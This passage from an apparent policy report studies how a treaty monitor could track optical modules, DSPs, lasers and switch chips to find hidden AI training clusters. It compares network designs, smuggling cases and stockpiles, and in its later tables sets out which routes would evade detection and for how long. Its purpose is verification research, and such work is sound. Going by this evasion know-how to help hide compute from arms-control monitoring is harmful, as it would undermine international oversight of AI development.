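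Cignal AI (2026) expects sales of co-packaged optics to start growing in 2027 and to exceed 30 million ports a year by 2030. Many of those ports would replace copper inside racks, so sales of pluggable modules need not fall as fast as co-packaged sales rise. 鲍 reports in *Lumentum电话会* that Lumentum's largest customer for the necessary lasers plans to deploy at scale in 2028. If a treaty took effect in the next year or two, nearly all clusters would still use pluggable modules at that point.

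Co-packaged switches would remove most of a cluster's modules and DSPs. In current designs, the network card at the accelerator's end of each link still uses a pluggable module, so the example cluster would keep 65,536 modules, one per accelerator. This ratio would stay the same however many tiers the network had, so a monitor could estimate a cluster's size from its module count more reliably than it can now.

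Lasers would also become easier to track. Lambda's switches have 144 ports each, so a full two-tier network connects 144²/2 = 10,368 accelerators with 216 switches. Huxiu's *光模块股价退潮，AI光互连的革命才刚刚开始* (2026) gives the same number of switches for a cluster of about 10,000. Each switch has 18 laser modules, for a total of 3,888, whereas ordinary switches would need 31,104 transceiver modules at 800 gigabits each. A removable laser module is large enough to carry a serial number that the switch could read, unlike a laser chip inside a transceiver.

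The parts also come from fewer sellers. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Spectrum-X Ethernet Photonics Enters Full Production With 4x Fewer Lasers* lists one company for each stage of Nvidia's supply chain: TSMC for the photonic chips, SPIL for packaging, Lumentum for laser chips, TFC for laser subassemblies and Foxconn for the finished switch. TrendForce says only a few suppliers can mass-produce the optical engines. A monitor could compare the records of all five companies, but the final sale would appear in the books of Nvidia, which also sells the accelerators.

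Chinese companies are trying a related design, near-packaged optics, which puts the optical engine on the circuit board close to the chip but in its own package. Huxiu reports that Huawei launched an accelerator system with such optics in September 2026 and that Alibaba introduced a similar one. It is unclear how many they will build. If Huawei makes the engines or buys them directly, sales records from Innolight and other module makers would not include them.

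### Copper cables

A plain copper cable needs no module, DSP or laser, but Patel and colleagues put its reach at two meters at best for lanes of 200 gigabits per second. That is enough to connect accelerators within a rack or to the next rack. Nvidia's 72-accelerator racks already use copper for all their internal links, and the company plans to keep using it there for as long as it can, even though optical links would let it spread those accelerators over several racks.

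Active electrical cables reach several meters because a signal-processing chip in each end re-times the data. Such a cable uses no lasers but has as many signal-processing chips as the two optical modules it replaces. Credo and Marvell, which design optical DSPs, also make chips for these cables, so a monitor that asked them only for optical DSP sales would miss the cable chips.

If the example cluster used active cables for all links between accelerators and the bottom tier, it would need a third fewer modules but 131,072 cable chips. The upper tiers would still need optical links, because at 72 accelerators per rack the cluster would fill more than 900 racks, and many of its links would be tens of meters long.

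### Optical circuit switches

An optical circuit switch redirects light from one fiber to another, often with tiny movable mirrors. It doesn't convert the light to electricity or read packets, so it contains no switch chip and needs no modules of its own. But it can't send successive packets to different places, because changing a path typically takes milliseconds. Paths that rarely change suit training, in which the same accelerators exchange data in the same pattern for long periods.

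Replacing the top tier of the example cluster with optical circuit switches would remove 1,024 of the 5,120 switch chips and the 65,536 modules plugged into those 1,024 chips. The other modules would stay, with their DSPs and lasers. Marvell's *Optical Circuit Switching for Scaling AI* describes a 2026 demonstration in which a Lumentum circuit switch worked with several kinds of DSP-based module.

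The network Google published for its fourth-generation TPU goes much further. Copper links join 64 accelerators into a 4 × 4 × 4 cube, and optical links connect the cube's six faces to circuit switches. The TPUs forward data for one another, so the network has no switch chips. Each face has 16 links, which makes 96 per cube, or 1.5 modules per accelerator if each link has its own module. However, data for a distant accelerator has to pass through many others, and a state would need accelerators with this forwarding ability built in.

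Cignal AI's *OCS Market to Top $8 Billion by 2030* (2026) says Google's TPU networks are still the only high-volume use of optical circuit switches. Nvidia plans to add them to a future system that joins 576 accelerators, with significant volume from 2028. Google used to develop its circuit switches internally but has started ordering from Lumentum, Coherent and Huber+Suhner. Cignal AI profiles more than 20 vendors using several different technologies, so the circuit switches themselves would make a poor chokepoint.

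The modules that work with optical circuit switches may be more distinctive. Light loses some strength in the switch, and each extra fiber takes up another port. Buyers therefore prefer modules that put all their channels on one fiber, and increasingly order custom versions with stronger lasers or with parts that let one fiber carry light both ways. It would be unusual in 2026 for a company other than Google to order 100,000 such modules.

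### Older and slower parts

Modules rated at 400G are easier to obtain unnoticed than 800G ones because more companies can make them and their DSPs, and ordinary data centers use them in large numbers. Cignal AI's *Datacom Optical Component Revenue Doubles to $7.7 Billion in 1Q26* (2026) reports shipments of almost 20 million modules at 400G and above in the first quarter of 2026. More than half were 800G, so fewer than 10 million were 400G. According to DIGITIMES, demand for 400G modules remained high.

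To keep the same bandwidth, the example cluster would need 786,432 of these modules. A monitor would struggle to notice them in industry totals, which are uncertain even for past years. Cignal AI counted over 40 million modules at 400G and above in 2025, while Vallo's firm, Yole Group, counted over 55 million. The difference of about 15 million modules would be enough for 19 such clusters.

Many 100G modules are simpler still, with four lanes of 25 gigabits per second that use two-level signaling and need only a basic re-timing chip instead of a PAM4 DSP. Matching the original bandwidth would take 3.1 million of these modules and eight times as many fibers. A state would be more likely to accept a slower network and change how it trains its models.

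### Training that communicates less

Low-communication methods divide the accelerators into groups, each with a full copy of the model. Each group trains on its own for many steps, and then the groups average their changes to the model, instead of averaging gradients at every step. Researchers at Google DeepMind published one such method, DiLoCo, in 2023. Its groups trained for about 500 steps between exchanges, though the researchers tested it on models far smaller than today's largest.

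For a model with 100 billion parameters, each group would send nearly 400 gigabytes of changes per exchange. If a step took 10 seconds and the groups made an exchange every 500 steps, each group would need an average of only 0.64 gigabits per second, far below the 25-gigabit threshold in the draft treaty's definition of a cluster.

Splitting the example cluster into 32 sites of 2,048 accelerators would reduce the number of parts, because 64-port switch chips can connect a site of that size in two tiers. The sites would need 3,072 switch chips in total instead of 5,120, and 262,144 modules instead of 393,216. Smaller groups would reduce the number further. In the extreme case, each group would be a single rack with copper cables inside, and the cluster would need almost no fast optical parts. The monitor would then have to rely on records of accelerators and of the switch chips inside the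 racks.

However, each group has to hold the whole model in memory, which becomes harder as models grow. Averaging among hundreds of groups also tends to make each training step less useful, so the state would need more computing for the same result. For a very large run split this way, the penalty could exceed the 30 percent that Scher and Thiergart think a determined state could tolerate.

Companies that train across several sites are mostly buying faster links instead of using fewer parts. IDTechEx describes Nvidia's Spectrum-XGS and Broadcom's Jericho4, which both connect AI clusters in different buildings. Cignal AI reports that Meta has begun its first large deployment of 800G coherent modules for this purpose. These networks add switch chips, DSPs and lasers, so a monitor should not assume that a training run spread over many sites needs fewer of them.

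### The designs compared

The table shows how much of each part the example cluster would still need, as a percentage of the baseline. It assumes four lasers in each ordinary 800G module and two in each 400G module. For co-packaged switches, it uses Nvidia's claim that they need a quarter as many lasers.

| Design | Modules | DSPs | Lasers | Switch chips | Use in 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
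| Linear receive (half the DSP) | 100% | 100%, but simpler | 100% | 100% | Probably small |
| Linear drive (no DSP) | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% | Probably small |
| Co-packaged switches, three tiers | 17% | 17% | 38% | 100% | About 0.5 to 2% of modules |
| Plain copper to the bottom tier | 67% | 67% | 67% | 100% | Standard inside racks |
| Active copper to the bottom tier | 67% | 67%, plus cable chips | 67% | 100% | Common on short links |
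| Circuit switches as the top tier | 83% | 83% | 83% | 80% | Rare |
| Google's TPU layout | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0% | In volume at Google |
| 400G modules and 25.6-terabit switch chips | 200% | 200% | 100% | 200% | Widespread |
| Low-communication training at 32 sites | 67% | 67% | 67% | 60% | Little known use |

Every design in the table keeps at least a quarter of the lasers, while linear drive eliminates DSPs and Google's layout eliminates switch chips. More of the designs keep the full number of switch chips than of lasers, so the switch chip count is a steadier measure of the size of a cluster with a conventional network. The table omits VCSELs, which can replace indium phosphide lasers on short links.

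The whole industry is adopting co-packaged optics, copper inside racks and circuit switches, and the monitor would have time to adapt. Nvidia announced its co-packaged switches in March 2025, at least two years before TrendForce expects them to reach high volume. In that time the monitor could add optical engines and laser modules to its list and register their makers.

Linear-drive modules, 400G parts and low-communication training are more useful to a state acting alone, because the parts are already on sale and the training method needs only software. They also work well together, because slower lanes make it easier to do without a DSP, and training that communicates less can tolerate slower lanes. A state that combined them could avoid Marvell's and Broadcom's DSPs, but it would still have to obtain lasers and switch chips, as well as more accelerators to make up for the lost efficiency.

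Even the design changes that a monitor can plan for make it harder to estimate how many accelerators the missing parts could connect. A thousand missing modules could connect 167 accelerators in the baseline network but 1,000 in a network of co-packaged switches. The monitor could look up a declared cluster's network design in the register that the draft treaty requires, but for a hidden cluster it would have to assume the design that connects the most accelerators with the missing parts.

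## Diversion, resale and stockpiles

Export controls on AI chips have already tested how well records at a few suppliers can track chips when a buyer is determined to evade the rules. Nvidia sells most of the world's accelerators and TSMC makes them, yet many controlled chips have reached Chinese buyers that American rules exclude. In most known cases, the seller recorded the right quantity but was wrong about where the chips would end up.

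### The Sophgo case

TSMC says it has not supplied Huawei since September 2020, when American rules cut the company off. Clarke's *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find* reports that TSMC kept making chips for Sophgo, a Chinese designer that was not on a restricted list at the time. In the fall of 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to see who made them, found a TSMC die (a single piece of silicon) in one of Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerators. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that the die matched a chip Sophgo had ordered (*TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say*, Claims Journal, 2025).

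At first, it seemed possible that the die was old stock left over from before the restrictions, when TSMC had made an earlier version of the accelerator. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC* raised this possibility but doubted that Huawei had enough left to sell over half a million processors in 2024. The match with Sophgo's design suggested a newer source.

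TSMC alerted the US government and stopped shipments to Sophgo, which denied any business relationship with Huawei. In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending China any chips of 7 nanometers or finer that could be used for AI. In January 2025 the department put Sophgo on the same restricted list as Huawei and issued the foundry due diligence rule. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a fine of more than $1 billion, because penalties can reach twice the value of the illegal sales, but the government had taken no public action against TSMC by then.

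Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, put the number of dies at nearly 3 million, while government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million and that Huawei had them all (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*). Huawei's next accelerator, the Ascend 910C, uses two such dies. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) assumes that 75 percent survive packaging. At that rate, the dies would yield 750,000 to 1.125 million accelerators, enough for 11 to 17 clusters the size of the example with 65,536 accelerators.

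A monitor that only counted wafers at TSMC would probably have had the right total and still missed the diversion. To catch it, the monitor would also have had to ask what Sophgo did with the chips. A designer that receives 2 million AI dies should be able to show them in stock or name the customers who have them, and a yearly material balance would have shown that Sophgo could do neither. But Sophgo is in China, so inspectors would have needed the Chinese government's permission to check its answer.

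The case was also easier to detect than a secret cluster would be. Huawei was selling the 910B commercially, so outsiders had a chance to get one and open it, whereas a state would not sell the equipment in a hidden cluster. The die was incriminating because TSMC was not allowed to make chips for Huawei at all. A Marvell DSP in a Chinese module is normal, so a teardown would prove very little without an identification number traceable to a particular sale.

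### Estimates of accelerator smuggling

In a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank, Grunewald and Fist estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Those chips would have provided 1 to 40 percent of the computing power for training that China acquired that year, with a median of 10 percent.

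They had no count of smuggled chips, so they ran a simulation based on press reports and online listings. It covers two kinds of smuggling:

- **Many small sellers.** The number of sellers ranges from 38 to 150, based on about 70 who were openly advertising controlled chips. Each sells between 17 and 1,000 chips a month.
- **A few cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia.** Between one and ten companies each buy 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and pass on 40 to 99 percent of them.

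Grunewald and Fist give a 75 percent chance that only the small sellers matter, a 20 percent chance that both kinds do, and a 5 percent chance that the framework is wrong, so the small sellers determine most of the result. The geometric midpoints of the ranges are about 75 sellers and 130 chips a month each, or 117,000 chips a year in total, which is close to the published median.

Sales per seller is the least certain figure, since the top of its range is almost 60 times the bottom. Grunewald and Fist also say they concentrated on how smuggling could succeed and probably underestimated its difficulties. As a rough check, they searched three Chinese websites and found 132 listings for controlled chips, of which 57 were for servers and 75 for single cards. Where sellers mentioned their stock, it averaged 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for cards. If every listing had matched those averages,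 the total would have been about 100,000 chips, but some listings were probably fake.

The estimate may not describe later years well, because buyers who can get an export license have less reason to smuggle. In January 2026 the US government began to review exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

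### Enforcement cases in 2025 and 2026

In early 2025 Singapore charged three people over $390 million worth of servers, which they had allegedly sent to Malaysia while lying about the final destination. The largest American case became public in March 2026, when the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) announced charges against three people over servers from an American manufacturer, widely believed to be Super Micro. One intermediary bought about $2.5 billion worth of the servers in 2024 and 2025, according to eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers*. About $510 million worth allegedly went to China within three weeks in the spring of 2025.

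$510 million would buy about 10,000 accelerators at $50,000 each, the price in another case that Grunewald and Fist describe. A monitor that received quarterly reports would have learned of those sales only after the servers had left. Inspections might not have helped either, since the defendants allegedly set up dummy servers to mislead inspectors. Inspectors would have to check that equipment works and that its identification number is genuine. One defendant, a contractor, pleaded guilty in October 2026 (China Economic Review, *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China*, 2026).

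That same month, federal agents arrested the owner of a California technology company, who is accused of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China through third countries (Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). Faisal counts eleven people charged in four cases filed between November 2025 and October 2026 (*Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China*, 2026). In all four, he writes, someone bought the hardware legally from an American supplier, and the diversion happened later in the supply chain.

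Other penalties involved less tightly controlled goods, which are a closer match for network parts:

- Seagate agreed in 2023 to pay $300 million for shipping more than $1.1 billion worth of hard drives to Huawei. Only three companies make hard drives, but that did not stop one of them from supplying a restricted customer.
- Bosch agreed to pay $36 million over $72 million in sales to Huawei between 2020 and 2024, as Morales (2026), in *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in ‘illicit’ sales*, reports.
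- Exyte, a German company, paid $1.5 million because distributors for one of its Chinese subsidiaries had passed $2.8 million worth of goods to a unit of the Chinese foundry SMIC. The law firm Troutman notes that Exyte reported this itself. The goods were EAR99, the category for items that American export rules cover but no control list names. They need a license only for certain buyers, uses or destinations.

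Enforcement took years in the cases with known dates. The conduct in the Super Micro case began around October 2023, 29 months before the charges. Bosch's penalty came about two years after its last sale and six after its first. Investigators may have known much earlier, so these gaps are upper limits on the time to detection, but the record excludes cases that nobody has detected.

Investigators also had few resources. Grunewald and Fist put the Bureau of Industry and Security's enforcement budget at $55 million in 2024, with six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. They write that someone can set up a shell company within days, but that uncovering what it does can take years. A treaty monitor with more staff and automatic access to both sides' records should be faster.

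### What carries over to network parts

Sellers of network parts could misidentify the final user just as easily. Marvell's records could be complete and accurate and still list a customer who was buying for someone else.

Network parts are much cheaper than accelerators, so their diversion is harder to notice. At six modules per accelerator and $1,000 per module, the modules for those 10,000 accelerators would cost $60 million, about an eighth as much as the servers. Banks and prosecutors would have less reason to look at a transaction of that size. If the same formula for fines applied, the maximum fine would be $120 million instead of about $1 billion.

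The parts are also smaller than accelerators and sold in far larger numbers. A missing shipment of 10,000 accelerators is serious in itself, while 60,000 fast modules are about 0.1 percent of a year's output.

Most network parts are not export-controlled, so Chinese buyers can usually order them legally. The lack of well-known smuggling cases is therefore almost no evidence of how hard these parts would be to smuggle. For the same reason, no agency has spent years learning which dealers are suspicious, as investigators have for accelerators.

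A treaty that required reports without banning sales would lead to less smuggling than export controls do. Many people who smuggle accelerators supply ordinary companies that can't buy them legally. If companies could buy modules freely as long as they reported them, most would have no reason to use a smuggler, and the remaining illegal trade would be more suspicious.

### Parts bought before an agreement

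A company's first material balance starts from the stock it declares. If an assembler has 3 million DSPs when the treaty takes effect and declares 2 million, every later balance can add up while the other million stay hidden. A state could also legally buy complete modules and switches during the negotiations, and a large government could easily afford them.

Huawei's AI chips show how long old parts can stay in use. By October 2025, a year after TSMC cut off Sophgo, TechInsights had found TSMC dies in several samples of the Ascend 910C, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). The samples also contained an older type of high-bandwidth memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Particle News' *Teardowns find TSMC and Samsung parts in Huawei AI chips* reports that both companies say they stopped selling to Huawei after the 2020 controls.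 Either Huawei had kept the memory for up to five years or it had bought it later through someone else, and a teardown could not show which.

Module makers already place very large orders in advance. In August 2026, Crealights Technology, a module maker based in Beijing, announced firm orders for about 10 million DSPs to be delivered in 2027. Crealights said it was buying early because of a shortage of high-end DSPs. The announcement, carried by I-Connect007, does not name the supplier or the DSP models.

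The order is large for the company. Crealights Technology's *Interim Report 2026* (2026) gives revenue of 798 million yuan (about $110 million) for the first half of the year. Even if all of that came from modules sold at only $100 each, Crealights would have shipped about 1.1 million in those six months. To use 10 million DSPs in a year, it would have to ship modules at more than four times that rate. Mainland Chinese customers provided 88 percent of its revenue, so many of the DSPs could end up in Chinese data centers.

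Nothing suggests that the order is for a hidden cluster. Crealights had just raised money on the Hong Kong stock exchange, and it says a lack of funds had kept it from meeting demand. But 10 million DSPs would be enough for 25 clusters like the example. If the company grew more slowly than planned and still had a tenth of them when a treaty took effect, those would be enough for two or three clusters.

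As with lasers, a monitor with access to the supplier's order book would learn of such an order months before delivery. Public announcements are a poor substitute, because private companies and state laboratories don't have to report their orders to public shareholders.

The monitor could trace parts bought before the treaty by collecting old sales records, as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues proposes for accelerators. American exporters generally have to keep export records for five years. These could show who bought DSPs and switch chips, and the buyers would then have to say where the parts were. The results would be incomplete, because companies lose track of old equipment. If buyers couldn't find 2 percent of the 40 million fast modules that Cignal AI counted for 2025, 800,000 would be missing, which is about the number of 400G modules the example cluster would need.

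### How long a stock stays useful

Commercial buyers lose interest in old parts quickly. Broadcom launched Tomahawk 5 in 2022 and by 2026 had finished designing Tomahawk 7, which has four times the bandwidth. Crealights wrote down its inventory by 43.3 million yuan in the first half of 2025 (7 percent of its cost of sales) and by 24.7 million yuan in the first half of 2026 (3 percent). A cloud company probably wouldn't want to hold a large stock for more than two or three years.

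However, the parts still work after their market value falls. The first DSPs for 800G modules date from 2020, and 800G modules still made up most shipments of fast modules in early 2026. Slower 400G products brought in 53 percent of Crealights's revenue in the first half of 2026. A network card or switch with faster ports can usually run those ports at an older speed, so a state could often use old modules with newer equipment.

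A stock of modules, DSPs or switch chips would probably remain useful to the builder of a hidden cluster for six to eight years. After two more generations of switch chips, the builder would need four times as many old chips as new ones for the same bandwidth, which would be inconvenient but possible. Lasers wear out mainly in use, so sealed storage should preserve them reasonably well, though the builder would need extra units to replace failures.

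A treaty might lengthen this period, since parts become obsolete mostly because competitors build faster clusters. If an agreement kept everyone else from training larger models, a cluster built from 2026 parts could remain close to the frontier into the 2030s. Better training methods would also let the same hardware produce more capable models. But a stock of modules would be of little use to the state without accelerators to match.

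### Resale of used parts

Data centers replace working equipment when they upgrade, and brokers buy and sell the used modules and switches. This trade is legal and mostly in small lots. Grunewald and Fist collected listings for accelerators, which can't be used to estimate how many fast modules are available secondhand. The supply should grow as cloud companies move from 400G to 800G and then to 1.6T.

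A monitor that followed only new sales would lose sight of a part once its first owner sold it. Requiring operators to report every resale would help, but brokers would be hard to supervise because there are many of them and a new one needs little more than a warehouse. Switch chips would be easier to follow than modules, since they stay inside switches that cost tens of thousands of dollars. A monitor could also ask operators to destroy old equipment, though they would want compensation and the waste would be considerable.

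### What a monitor would see, and when

The delays below are rough estimates. They assume monthly reports from buyers and sellers, yearly material balances, and inspections in countries that cooperate.

| Route | What the monitor would see | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| A customer buys for a hidden user | Correct quantities, but no products or data center to account for them | 6 to 18 months |
| A distributor diverts parts after delivery | A resale with no matching receipt | 1 to 3 months, or over a year if the buyer also lies |
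| An operator moves parts from a declared site | Serial numbers that inspectors cannot find | Until the next inspection |
| An assembler holds back part of a large order | Slightly high scrap or stock figures | A year or more, if ever |
| Someone buys used parts | A reported resale or disposal, then nothing | Possibly never |
| A state uses parts bought before the agreement | Gaps in old sales records | Possibly never |

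In countries that refuse inspections, the monitor would depend on intelligence, whistleblowers or criminal investigations, and the delay could easily exceed two years.

Large training runs usually take a few months, so a cluster built with diverted parts could finish at least one before most of these signs appeared. Installing thousands of accelerators also takes months, which would give the monitor some extra time. The monitor could gain more by asking about unusual orders before the parts ship, but this would not help with used parts or old stock, which can be obtained without a new order to the manufacturer.
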